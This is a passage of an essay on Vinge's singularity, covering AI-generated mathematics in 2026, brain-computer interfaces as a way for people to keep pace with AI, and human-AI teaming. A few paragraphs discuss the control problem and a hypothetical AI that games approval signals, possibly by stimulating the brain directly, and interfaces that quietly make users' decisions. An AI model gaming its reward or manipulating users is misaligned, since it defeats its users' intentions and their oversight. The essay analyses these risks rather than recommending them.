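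Another commenter, Michael Nielsen, observed that outsiders can also rule some things out. For example, if relativity is right, no mind will send a signal faster than light, however intelligent it is.

Vinge gave some ground. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" and was going by intuition, and he put more weight on a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "less understandable" than progress in the past. He also described a kind of superhuman that outsiders could half follow. Much of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious. A superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than ours, with an extraordinarily good intuition underneath. You could perhaps talk to such a being and make sense of its decisions, but you would have no idea where its hunches came from. (Nor, perhaps, would it.)

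The milder claim is far easier to defend, but it does not support a sharp line between participants who understand and outsiders who understand nothing, because things can become less understandable by degrees.

### Whether anything is beyond us in principle

Some critics went further than Finney and used the theory of computing to argue that no mind could be permanently beyond human understanding. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine can imitate any other, given the right program. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a machine of this kind can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has enough time and tape, as can a person with a pencil and enough time and paper.

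*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Damien Sullivan's complaint that believers in an incomprehensible AI "exploit the Church-Turing thesis" and then assume that the AI does something no Turing machine could do. Sullivan compared the gap between us and a superhuman mind to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. For Vinge to be right, it would have to be more like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence for that. Hanson agreed, and thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important, though he admitted that the apparent generality of human language had "seduced" him.

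Sullivan also pointed out that people already live with things too complex for one mind. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Boeing manages because for every part there is somebody who can explain it to the others. Outsiders might understand superhuman work in the same way if it can be divided into parts that a person can understand. Adding more people would not help if an idea makes sense only to a mind that holds all of it at once.

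The physicist David Deutsch made a fuller case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being could. He compares human thought to a number system. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits are enough to write every whole number if a digit's place fixes its value, and no other notation could write more of them. Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump and that other animals never did. In his view, only speed and memory limit us now, and we can add to both with paper and computers. He regards the idea that something could be explicable yet forever beyond our understanding as little better than belief in the supernatural.

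This argument assumes that every mind is a kind of computer, which the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose dispute. The assumption does little to weaken Deutsch's position here, because Vinge himself wrote that if either critic is right, there may never be a singularity.

A more doubtful assumption is that a being that can carry out any computation can also understand any explanation. A clerk could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, and (very slowly) play like a grandmaster without knowing why any of the moves were good. Turing's proof covers only the clerk's calculations. Deutsch's claim about understanding is an unproven conjecture, though it fits human history rather well.

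A defender of Vinge could also accept everything Deutsch says and reply that it doesn't help any actual outsider. You can write any whole number using the digits 0 to 9, but writing one a billion digits long would take about 32 years at one digit a second, without sleep. Understanding is probably harder than writing, because you have to see how the parts fit together, and paper does little to increase how much you can think about at once. Deutsch could answer that people invent ideas that shorten long arguments, as the young Gauss did with his pairs of numbers. They often do, but logicians have known since the 1930s that in any consistent system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, so a shortcut doesn't always exist.

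Time also matters because the minds in question would keep changing. A 1998 post to the email list, *Re: The Singularity*, compared the outsider to an old 8086 processor trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The outsider's understanding would be real when it came, but it might be out of date. Deutsch's remedy is to borrow speed and memory from machines. That might well work, but someone who uses a computer to think faster and remember more is already becoming a participant.

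### Predicting, checking, following and producing

Much of this disagreement comes from using "understand" to mean several things. An outsider might predict an outcome, check a result, follow an explanation, or come up with the idea. Suppose a machine reports that it can write 9,991 as the product of two smaller whole numbers.

- You can predict something about the answer before you see it. Both factors must be odd, because 9,991 is odd, and one must be less than 100, because 100 × 100 is already too big.
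- You can check the answer when it arrives. The machine offers 97 and 103, and one multiplication confirms that they work.
- You can follow an explanation. The machine points out that 9,991 is 10,000 − 9, or 100² − 3². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 100 − 3 and 100 + 3.
- To produce the answer yourself, you would have to notice those two squares. Failing that, you could try dividing by the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and succeed with the 25th, which is 97.

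So checking takes one multiplication, while finding may take 25 divisions. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. If each factor had 300 digits, a computer could still multiply them in far less than a second, but trying the primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions. (Mathematicians have much better methods than that, though none that they have published makes finding such factors on an ordinary computer anywhere near as easy as checking them.)

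Outsiders could therefore use superhuman answers without having superhuman ability, but only where a right answer can be checked quickly. If a machine recommends a tax reform, there is no quick way to test whether it is a good one. Checking also teaches you very little. Confirming that 97 × 103 = 9,991 doesn't show you how to factor 8,099, whereas someone who followed the explanation will see 8,100 − 1 and answer 89 × 91 almost at once.

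Finney's insects predict, and Vinge's goldfish fails to follow, so the two men may both have been right.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have recently had some experience of being outsiders. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

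The program Lean checks a proof by applying fixed rules, as a person does when multiplying 97 by 103. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone knows why. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI pulled three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* said the cause was a sign error that ruined the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae credited outside experts with catching the mistake, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relayed OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found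 the problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the more than half that lack Lean proofs.

Following the papers was harder still, even for specialists. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was similarly harsh about some of the other solutions. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder, and thought other people's work was better cited in the papers he looked at.

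One mathematician benefited from a result that perhaps nobody understood. The manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times in late November, reported that the result had helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim avoid some technical complications in his own work. Kim did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and mathematicians had not yet verified it.

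A person can even understand a published proof without understanding the one the computer checked, because the two may be different. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a computer to check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

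Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics asked its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. It also urged them to return to a science centred on human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the association's statement.

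None of this comes close to establishing Vinge's strong claim. Bad writing alone can make a paper unreadable, and nobody has shown that the ideas in these papers are beyond people. OpenAI had humans edit its paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, which would have been pointless if people couldn't understand the ideas. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers very quickly recognized the result's importance, writing in a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal".

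Vinge's milder claim is better supported, mostly because of the pace. Hansen's team posted its comparison online four weeks after the Navier-Stokes proof appeared. A single team that spent four weeks on each of the 372 families would need nearly 29 years. Many teams can share the work, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the results, but the model could produce many more papers in the meantime. It may already be choosing its own subjects. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. The company did not respond to the magazine on that point.

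The Riemann hypothesis, Vinge's example of a proof that participants would find obvious, may have been proved in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the help of the company's model Claude. 72news.ru cited a newspaper report that researchers had since verified the proof, though a claim this large deserves some caution until more mathematicians have checked it. Alpöge said it was strange that answers now often arrive before explanations. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. If she is right, a trained outsider can see much more in the proof than the page of symbols that Vinge's example suggests, but may still have to wait for somebody to explain why the result is true.

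## The case for coupling as a way to keep pace with machines

Waiting for someone to explain a proof about prime numbers does little harm, but waiting for an explanation would matter more if machines were running a power grid or designing their own successors. Some people who expect this want to join with AI before it happens. They care more about who will still have a say in the change than about who will understand it.

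Vinge made a modest version of this case in his 2005 talk. He wanted a soft takeoff because a hard one might happen too suddenly for rational planning. A hard takeoff could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the height of an arms race. He saw little point in banning research, and intelligence amplification (IA) appealed to him partly because nobody would have to order it. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of them without thinking about the singularity. He hoped that those who kept up could give events "some thoughtful consideration and control". The internet could bring in many other thoughtful people to give advice.

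This plan requires no implants, and the tools only have to help researchers understand more than they would without them. Its benefit is limited, though, because understanding a machine doesn't by itself give anyone control over it. A meteorologist with excellent instruments can follow a hurricane hour by hour but can't change its course. The forecast is useful because somebody can order an evacuation, and the equivalent here is a person with the authority to switch a machine off.

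At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, said that computers can communicate at about a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. At those rates, typing what a computer sends in one second would take more than 3,000 years. Musk thought the speed of the connection between the brain and its digital extension mattered most, especially from the brain outward. He suggested that a fast connection might help with the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a very capable machine doing what people want. He still hopes that users of Neuralink's implant will eventually send information faster than they could by speaking or typing, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Kurzweil made a similar complaint about phones in September 2026, when he told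 an audience that external devices slow people's access to AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

The comparison of a trillion bits with ten is not very meaningful, because most of the computer's trillion bits are raw data and a short instruction can set off an enormous amount of work, as Ashby's one-bit choice of a plumber set off his secretary's search. But there is a better argument for coupling. Suppose a machine can take a thousand steps in the time its user needs to type one instruction. Its owner can leave it idle between instructions or let it guess what the user would want, and an owner with competitors will let it guess. As machines get faster, they settle more details by guesswork, and the user loses influence without deciding to give it up. A user who could send ten times as much information in the same time could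 settle more of those details directly.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with machines would be better than coming into conflict with them. He wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first, and that two species which both want to be dominant are going to clash. He preferred "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he wrote, people may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main one. Altman's idea of a merge was broad enough to include both electrodes in the brain and everybody becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

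Altman has kept the idea but softened the language. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) cited this alongside the 2017 essay as evidence that he does not expect humanity to keep its current form for long. The two statements are easier to reconcile than the magazine suggests, since someone who wants to merge with a machine would presumably call that augmentation.

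Musk's and Altman's arguments are strongest when combined. If nobody can stop superhuman AI, people who stay separate from machines will lose influence, either gradually through delegation or suddenly in a conflict. People should therefore widen their connection to machines now, while machines still depend on them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. It argues that limits strict enough to avoid the danger would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and says the world will probably "roll the dice" instead. In that case, it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster.

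### What the companies are building

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull. A surgical robot threads fine electrodes from it into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the user's intended movements into commands for a computer. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive one. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and before the operation he used a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay, Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". This oversells the device. It moves a cursor, so Arbaugh would use a chatbot through the same on-screen interface as everyone else.

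Neuralink reported three participants in February 2025 and 21 in January 2026. On 25 November 2026 it put the number at "30+", according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The same day, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, which it described as the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage test that a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. LINK is now recruiting people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. The implant is still experimental.

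Neuralink raised $650 million from investors in June 2025, bringing its total to about $1.2 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants*. The company told MedTech Dive that it would use the money to reach more patients and to build devices that "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence". The second aim is the relevant one for keeping pace with machines, but the trials so far have tested only medical uses.

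Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, sends signals in the other direction, into the brain. A camera in a pair of glasses captures the scene, and electrodes stimulate the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes and optic nerves. The best published evidence comes from a monkey that moved its eyes towards an artificial spot of light in at least two-thirds of attempts, according to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*. Musk has spoken of later versions that would show infrared, ultraviolet and radar, but he compares the likely early picture to Atari graphics. He wrote in early December 2026 that the first human implant was coming soon. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) noted that he gave no date and named no patient, and that Neuralink had reported no human implant up to November. The FDA has given Blindsight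 a "breakthrough" designation, but IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* points out that this speeds up review and does not show that the device is safe or works.

The plan closest to Moravec's is to implant a healthy person. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, told a conference in Seoul in 2025 that he expected an "otherwise healthy" person to receive the implant in about three or four years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* gives 2030 as the target. According to the same article, the FDA's current permissions cover only patients with severe neurological conditions.

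Altman is pursuing the merge through a different company, Merge Labs, which he co-founded and which wants to connect with the brain without surgery. A company statement quoted in *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* describes technologies that "connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes". Two of its founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, had earlier worked on ultrasound at a non-profit then called Forest Neurotech. Will Biederman, who founded the non-profit with them, now runs a rival firm, Bridge Neurotech. According to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), Bridge's device bounces high-frequency sound off moving red blood cells to measure the speed and direction of blood flow. Because blood flow closely follows the activity of neurons, software can try to infer that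 activity from the flow. The non-profit's team had already used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. Merge Labs has not said what applications it plans to offer.

Reports of Merge Labs' first funding round differ slightly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg for $252 million and TechCrunch for $250 million. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a valuation of roughly $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI invested and that Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity", but gives no amount. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* says that OpenAI led the round, and one anonymous source said OpenAI invested the most.

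Altman therefore has a stake in both the AI and the interface. Musk does too, since he also founded the AI company xAI. This is a reason to look closely at the claim that joining with a machine makes people safer, though it doesn't make either man's arguments wrong.

### Whether joining with a machine makes it safe

A fast link lets you tell a machine what you want, but it does not give the machine the same goals. Similarly, a clearer phone line helps a salesman get your order right but doesn't change his incentive to earn a commission. Altman's "one team" needs members who care about each other, and electrodes can only connect them. Hudson (2017) raised this problem in *We're not in the Merge* within days of the essay's appearance, writing that Altman's version "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

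Even a perfect link between a person and an AI would do nothing to restrain an AI that somebody else runs with no human attached. Musk's argument about delegation strengthens this objection, because the owner of the unattached AI never has to wait for anyone.

Influence can also run from the machine to the person. If Altman's essay is right that the merge has already begun, it began with machines controlling people through a small screen. As signs of the merge, he wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He himself had "a very hard time resisting" the algorithms and got extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it.

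A direct link could strengthen that influence, even if it only reads the brain. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" and work with "limited and noisy signals". When a signal is noisy, the software has to fill in what is missing, and the weaker the signal, the more the result depends on the software's model of the user. This is harmless with a cursor. A Neuralink participant quoted in The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* said of a new decoder that the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go", and he would have noticed a miss because he could see the target. Now suppose you feel vaguely inclined to answer an invitation, and the software drafts a warm acceptance. It seems about right, so you send it. Because you had no finished intention to compare it with, you may never find out whether the software detected your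 decision or made it for you.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis had the opposite worry, that the human would keep control. He argued that evolution has left people with millions of years of "bloody baggage", while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If people were going to turn themselves into gods, he said, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection, but not the idea that Gannis should go first. He proposed encouraging public research, because nobody could ban secret military work, and letting as many people as possible benefit. He thought humanity as a whole was wiser than any one person. This approach would help against a single power-hungry participant, but it depends on who can get access, and large groups of people have often been violent too.

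Advocates of merging have a good reply to the worry about influence. Software already influences people through their phones, so refusing the link does not let them escape it. If software is going to shape what people want anyway, they may be better off with a channel that lets them push back quickly and in detail. Advocates can also hope that a direct link would help give machines the right aims in the first place. Much of what people value is hard to express in written instructions. An interface might detect a user's disapproval before the user could explain it, and a machine trained on thousands of such reactions might learn what the user cares about much better than one trained on typed complaints.

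This is the most promising version of the safety claim, and it may be partly true, but somebody still has to build a machine that treats the flinch as a reason to change its plans. A machine trained only to produce signs of approval could learn to produce them by any means that worked. If it could also write to the brain, the quickest way might be to cause the feeling of approval directly, much as the fictional computer made the monkey want the right chess piece. A read-only link would prevent this, though the machine could still influence the user through the screen. A fast link could make a well-designed machine considerably better at serving its user, but people would still have to design the machine well, which is most of what Musk hoped the link would help with.

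### Four years and twelve doublings

Even if a brain-computer link did everything its advocates hope, it would still have to arrive in time, and AI has been advancing much faster than brain surgery.

The research organisation METR measures progress in AI by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length for an 80 percent success rate was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in June. At that rate, task length would double twelve times in four years, a 4,096-fold increase. If AI models can do 16-hour tasks today, they could do tasks of about 65,000 hours in four years, which is more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

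This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. METR already regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test the best models properly. Trends this steep also often flatten, and doing tasks 4,000 times as long doesn't require 4,000 times the intelligence. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how much could change while an interface goes through its trials.

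Neuralink took more than seven years to go from its founding to its first patient, and nearly three more to reach a pivotal trial. The FDA rejected its first application in 2022, according to a news-agency report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai (*Musk's brain implant company given human study approval*), and approved its first human study in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The company has not said how long LINK will take. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that doctors will follow participants for up to 24 months after surgery. If so, up to six doublings, or a factor of 64, would pass between the last operation and the last check-up, before the FDA considers whether to let Neuralink sell the device.

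Musk's predictions have been much too optimistic. Between 2019 and May 2023 he predicted at least four times that human trials were about to begin. In July 2024 he spoke of a thousand patients by 2026, and in March 2025 he expected a human to receive Blindsight before the end of that year. He then promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Wants To Make Neuralink Surgeries Fully Automated This 2026* (2026) reported. The number of participants rose from 21 in January 2026 to a little over 30 in November, doubling about every 19 months. At that pace, Neuralink would need about eight more years to reach a thousand. Growth might well speed up now that a larger trial is open, and it was faster in 2025, when the number rose from three in February to 12 in September.

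All these people are patients, and reaching healthy users will probably take longer. Somebody who cannot move their hands may gain enough from controlling a cursor to justify opening the skull. A healthy person can already use a mouse, so the operation would have to be far safer, or the device would have to do something that hands cannot. Biederman, whose company is trying to avoid surgery, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. Seo's target of 2030 is at most about four years away, roughly the period of the twelve doublings, and it is a target for one person.

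Advocates can answer that AI will speed up interface research as well. OpenAI says it will work with Merge Labs on AI models for science that should accelerate neuroscience, bioengineering and device design. There is already some evidence from Neuralink, which announced in October 2026 that models trained on 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings had kept its decoders working for weeks without recalibration. It also transferred a model from one participant to another with 99 percent of it unchanged, and the transferred model did better than the second participant's usual decoder. If that holds up for more people, each new user could start with much of the learning already done.

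The gains so far are in software, though, and some of the delays come from the body. A few weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the electrode threads pulled back out of his brain. Engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing their algorithms, but that could not put the threads back. Neuralink could test its remedies for the problem only in later patients. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's report that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients.

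Suppose a new interface takes ten years, six for research and design and four for surgery, follow-up and official review. AI that made the research and design ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other four years would remain, enough for all twelve doublings. Regulators could shorten those years by accepting smaller trials or shorter follow-up, but they would have to accept more risk to people's brains. Neuralink is also making the surgery simpler. In June 2026 it announced its first operation in which the threads went through the dura, the brain's protective membrane, without surgeons removing it. The same AI that helps neuroscientists would also help AI researchers, who don't have to wait for patients to recover from surgery.

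Avoiding implants is a more convincing way to save time. If Merge Labs or Bridge can build a device that works from outside the skull, its trials might be much shorter. Ordinary tools are quicker still. Altman counted friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, and Vinge's 2005 proposal did not depend on surgery. A company can improve such a tool for millions of people in an afternoon, so the timetable for implants doesn't count against Vinge's plan. It does weaken the hope that a much wider channel will let people keep pace, because that would require hardware nobody has yet built for healthy users.

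A pause in AI development could also give people more time. Each year of the pause would prevent three doublings at the 2026 rate, a factor of eight. Interface research could continue, since companies could still improve the small models that decode brain signals. But to cover the four years of surgery and review in the example above, the pause would have to last four years and hold nearly everywhere. Once it ended, machines would start to pull ahead again, unless people had used the time to decide how to restart more carefully. Participants might help with that decision, as Vinge hoped.

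The reply fits awkwardly with the rest of the case. Altman wrote in 2017 that the co-evolution of people and AI "probably cannot be stopped", although he also called for worldwide coordination, and Vinge thought banning research was futile. If they are right, nobody can count on a long pause, but if governments can hold AI back for years, people have less reason to rush to merge with it.

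## The case that the human part would hold the pair back

Even if governments gave people all the time they needed, and somebody built a safe, fast link for healthy users, the person at one end would still be thinking with an ordinary brain. Several writers who take superhuman intelligence seriously, including Vinge, doubt that a person and machine linked this way could keep up with a machine working alone.

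Bostrom made the best-known case against implants in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He started with the risks of surgery, which include infection, bleeding, electrodes moving out of place and cognitive decline. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group at verbal fluency, selective attention, naming colours and remembering words.

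Bostrom's point about surgical risk will probably weaken the most with time. Deep brain stimulators send current into structures far below the brain's surface, while a device like Neuralink's records from the outer layer, so the side effects of one are a poor guide to those of the other. Surgeons may also get much better. But the rest of his argument would hold even if the operation were very safe.

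Bostrom argued that healthy people can already use their eyes and hands to get most of what an implant might offer. The retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and the visual cortex is already adapted to interpret them. More data would not make a person think or learn much faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to make sense of it. To remove that limit, engineers would have to upgrade nearly all of the brain. Bostrom pointed out that a prosthesis for the whole brain would be artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, and that it could run outside the body without surgery.

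The figure for the retina covers only information going into the brain. Information leaves through the fingers and the voice far more slowly, and Musk's complaint is about this output. Bostrom also moves rather quickly from improving part of the brain to replacing all of it. There could be a long period when engineers can replace only some of the brain's functions, and a hybrid might then be the best thinker. Bostrom could answer that a hybrid doesn't require surgery, since a person with a laptop already is one.

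Chalmers is equally doubtful that the brain can keep up with the machines, although he wants people to join them. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he lists four possible outcomes for people in a world with much more intelligent systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He compares isolation to a culture that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. He thinks living alongside the machines as inferiors may be unworkable, because they would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and that it could make our lives matter much less. He allows that it might be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else. He therefore prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, but he thinks this will probably mean giving up the biological core in the long run.

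In his 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that biological life has its virtues but that in this context it "doesn't have legs". He saw the same limit in networks of people and computers. However good the network, the human side can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

### How long the machine has to wait

A standard piece of arithmetic shows how much a slow component costs. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a person has to do a share *h* of the work at human speed, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than a person would. The pair is then faster than the person alone by a factor of

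1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and the person must still do five of them when working with a machine. A machine that is 100 times faster finishes the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes. The pair needs 5.95 hours in total, which makes it about 17 times as fast as the person alone. Even if the machine took no time, the person's five hours would remain, so the pair could never be more than 20 times as fast.

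If the machine becomes ten times faster again, the pair improves from 17 times human speed to just under 20, while the machine working alone goes from 100 times to 1,000. For the pair to be at least half as fast as that machine, the person could do only about a thousandth of the work, or six minutes of the 100 hours.

A brain-computer interface would help only modestly, because it shortens only the time spent on communication. If one of the person's five hours goes on reading and typing and the other four on thinking, a perfect link would eliminate the first hour, making the pair 20 times as fast as the person alone instead of 17. The four hours of thinking would remain, and if human thought runs at about 10 bits per second, as one estimate has it, a faster connection would not shorten them.

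This arithmetic matters only once machines can also do the human's five hours of work. Until then the pair has no faster rival, because everybody has to wait for a person at some point. The arithmetic also assumes that the job stays the same size, but people with faster tools usually take on bigger jobs. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point in a 1988 reply to Amdahl's argument about computers with many processors.

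Suppose the person still puts in five hours, and the machine, now 1,000 times faster, then works for 95. Together they do 95,005 hours' worth of human work in 100 hours, a speed-up of about 950, so the person hardly slows the machine down. But each hour of the person's attention now covers 19,000 hours' worth of the machine's work, up from 19 when the machine worked at human speed. The person keeps up by looking at a thousandth as large a share of the work.

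### Supplying the goals

Brin's division of labour, in which computers act as a new outer cortex and people supply the desires and aims, involves this trade-off. Wanting something takes very little time, and a sentence of instructions can start years of work. If people are needed only for their goals, the human share can shrink almost to nothing without excluding anyone.

Brin's scheme borrows from the way the brain already works. The hypothalamus, a small and very old structure, helps to make a person hungry, and the cortex works out how to get to the shops and what to cook. The hypothalamus doesn't slow down this planning, which suggests that the human might not slow down the machine. But the human would then have the role of the hypothalamus, supplying the wants and none of the planning.

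Setting goals is also harder to separate from the work than it looks, because people often find out what they want only when they see their options. A town council might ask a machine to cut heating costs by a third without making anyone suffer. The cheapest plan would leave forty old houses chilly for an hour on the coldest mornings, and the next cheapest would close the swimming pool in January. The council has never decided how to weigh chilly houses against a closed pool, because nobody knew it would have to. It can look into the details, which takes time, or let the machine guess which plan it would prefer.

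A person can ignore most of the engineering and still take part, provided they hear about the choices they would care about and can stop the work when it isn't what they meant. But someone has to pick those choices out of thousands. If the machine does, the person depends on its judgement of what matters to them and may not notice if it leaves something out.

A person who only states a wish and collects the result, as with Ashby's intelligence-amplifier, is more like a customer than a participant. Without coupling, there is no reason to expect the person's own abilities to grow. People who want to understand the change as well as direct it need to follow more of the work, and the machine then has to wait for them.

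### Chess teams

Waiting for a person could still be worthwhile if the person improved the result. Chess is a good test of this because everyone agrees on the goal and the human can contribute only by helping to find better moves.

In 1993 Vinge noted that chess programs could already beat almost all human players, and asked how much work had been done on how a human could use that power to get "something even better". He suggested allowing human-computer teams in some tournaments. He thought this could help research on intelligence amplification, just as allowing computers in tournaments had helped AI research.

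In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player allowed to consult a computer during the games. Kasparov recalled in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that they drew 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers had removed his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that a computer can narrow the gap in strength between two players, but neither human-computer team played against a computer alone, so it did not test whether the humans added anything.

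A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament on the internet let people and computers enter in any combination. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players with computers and a worse method.

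This is still the best result from Vinge's proposal. It was only one tournament, but it suggests that people could improve on chess machines at least eight years after one had beaten the world champion. The amateurs understood chess less well than their opponents did, but they understood their computers, which is perhaps a more useful skill for Moravec's purposes.

Chess programs have improved enormously since then. Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on lists where programs play one another, while the highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable. But under the usual rating formula, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, so a player 700 points behind would average fewer than two points in 100 games.

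That gap shows what happens to a human who plays alone. Correspondence chess better shows what a human adds to a program, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use computers. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. A person choosing among a program's suggestions evidently rarely finds a win that the opponent's program missed. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, in which case there is little left for anyone to add. In work with no such ceiling, people might stay useful for longer.

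### More than a hundred experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same effect in a much wider range of tasks. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of other people's experiments, covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

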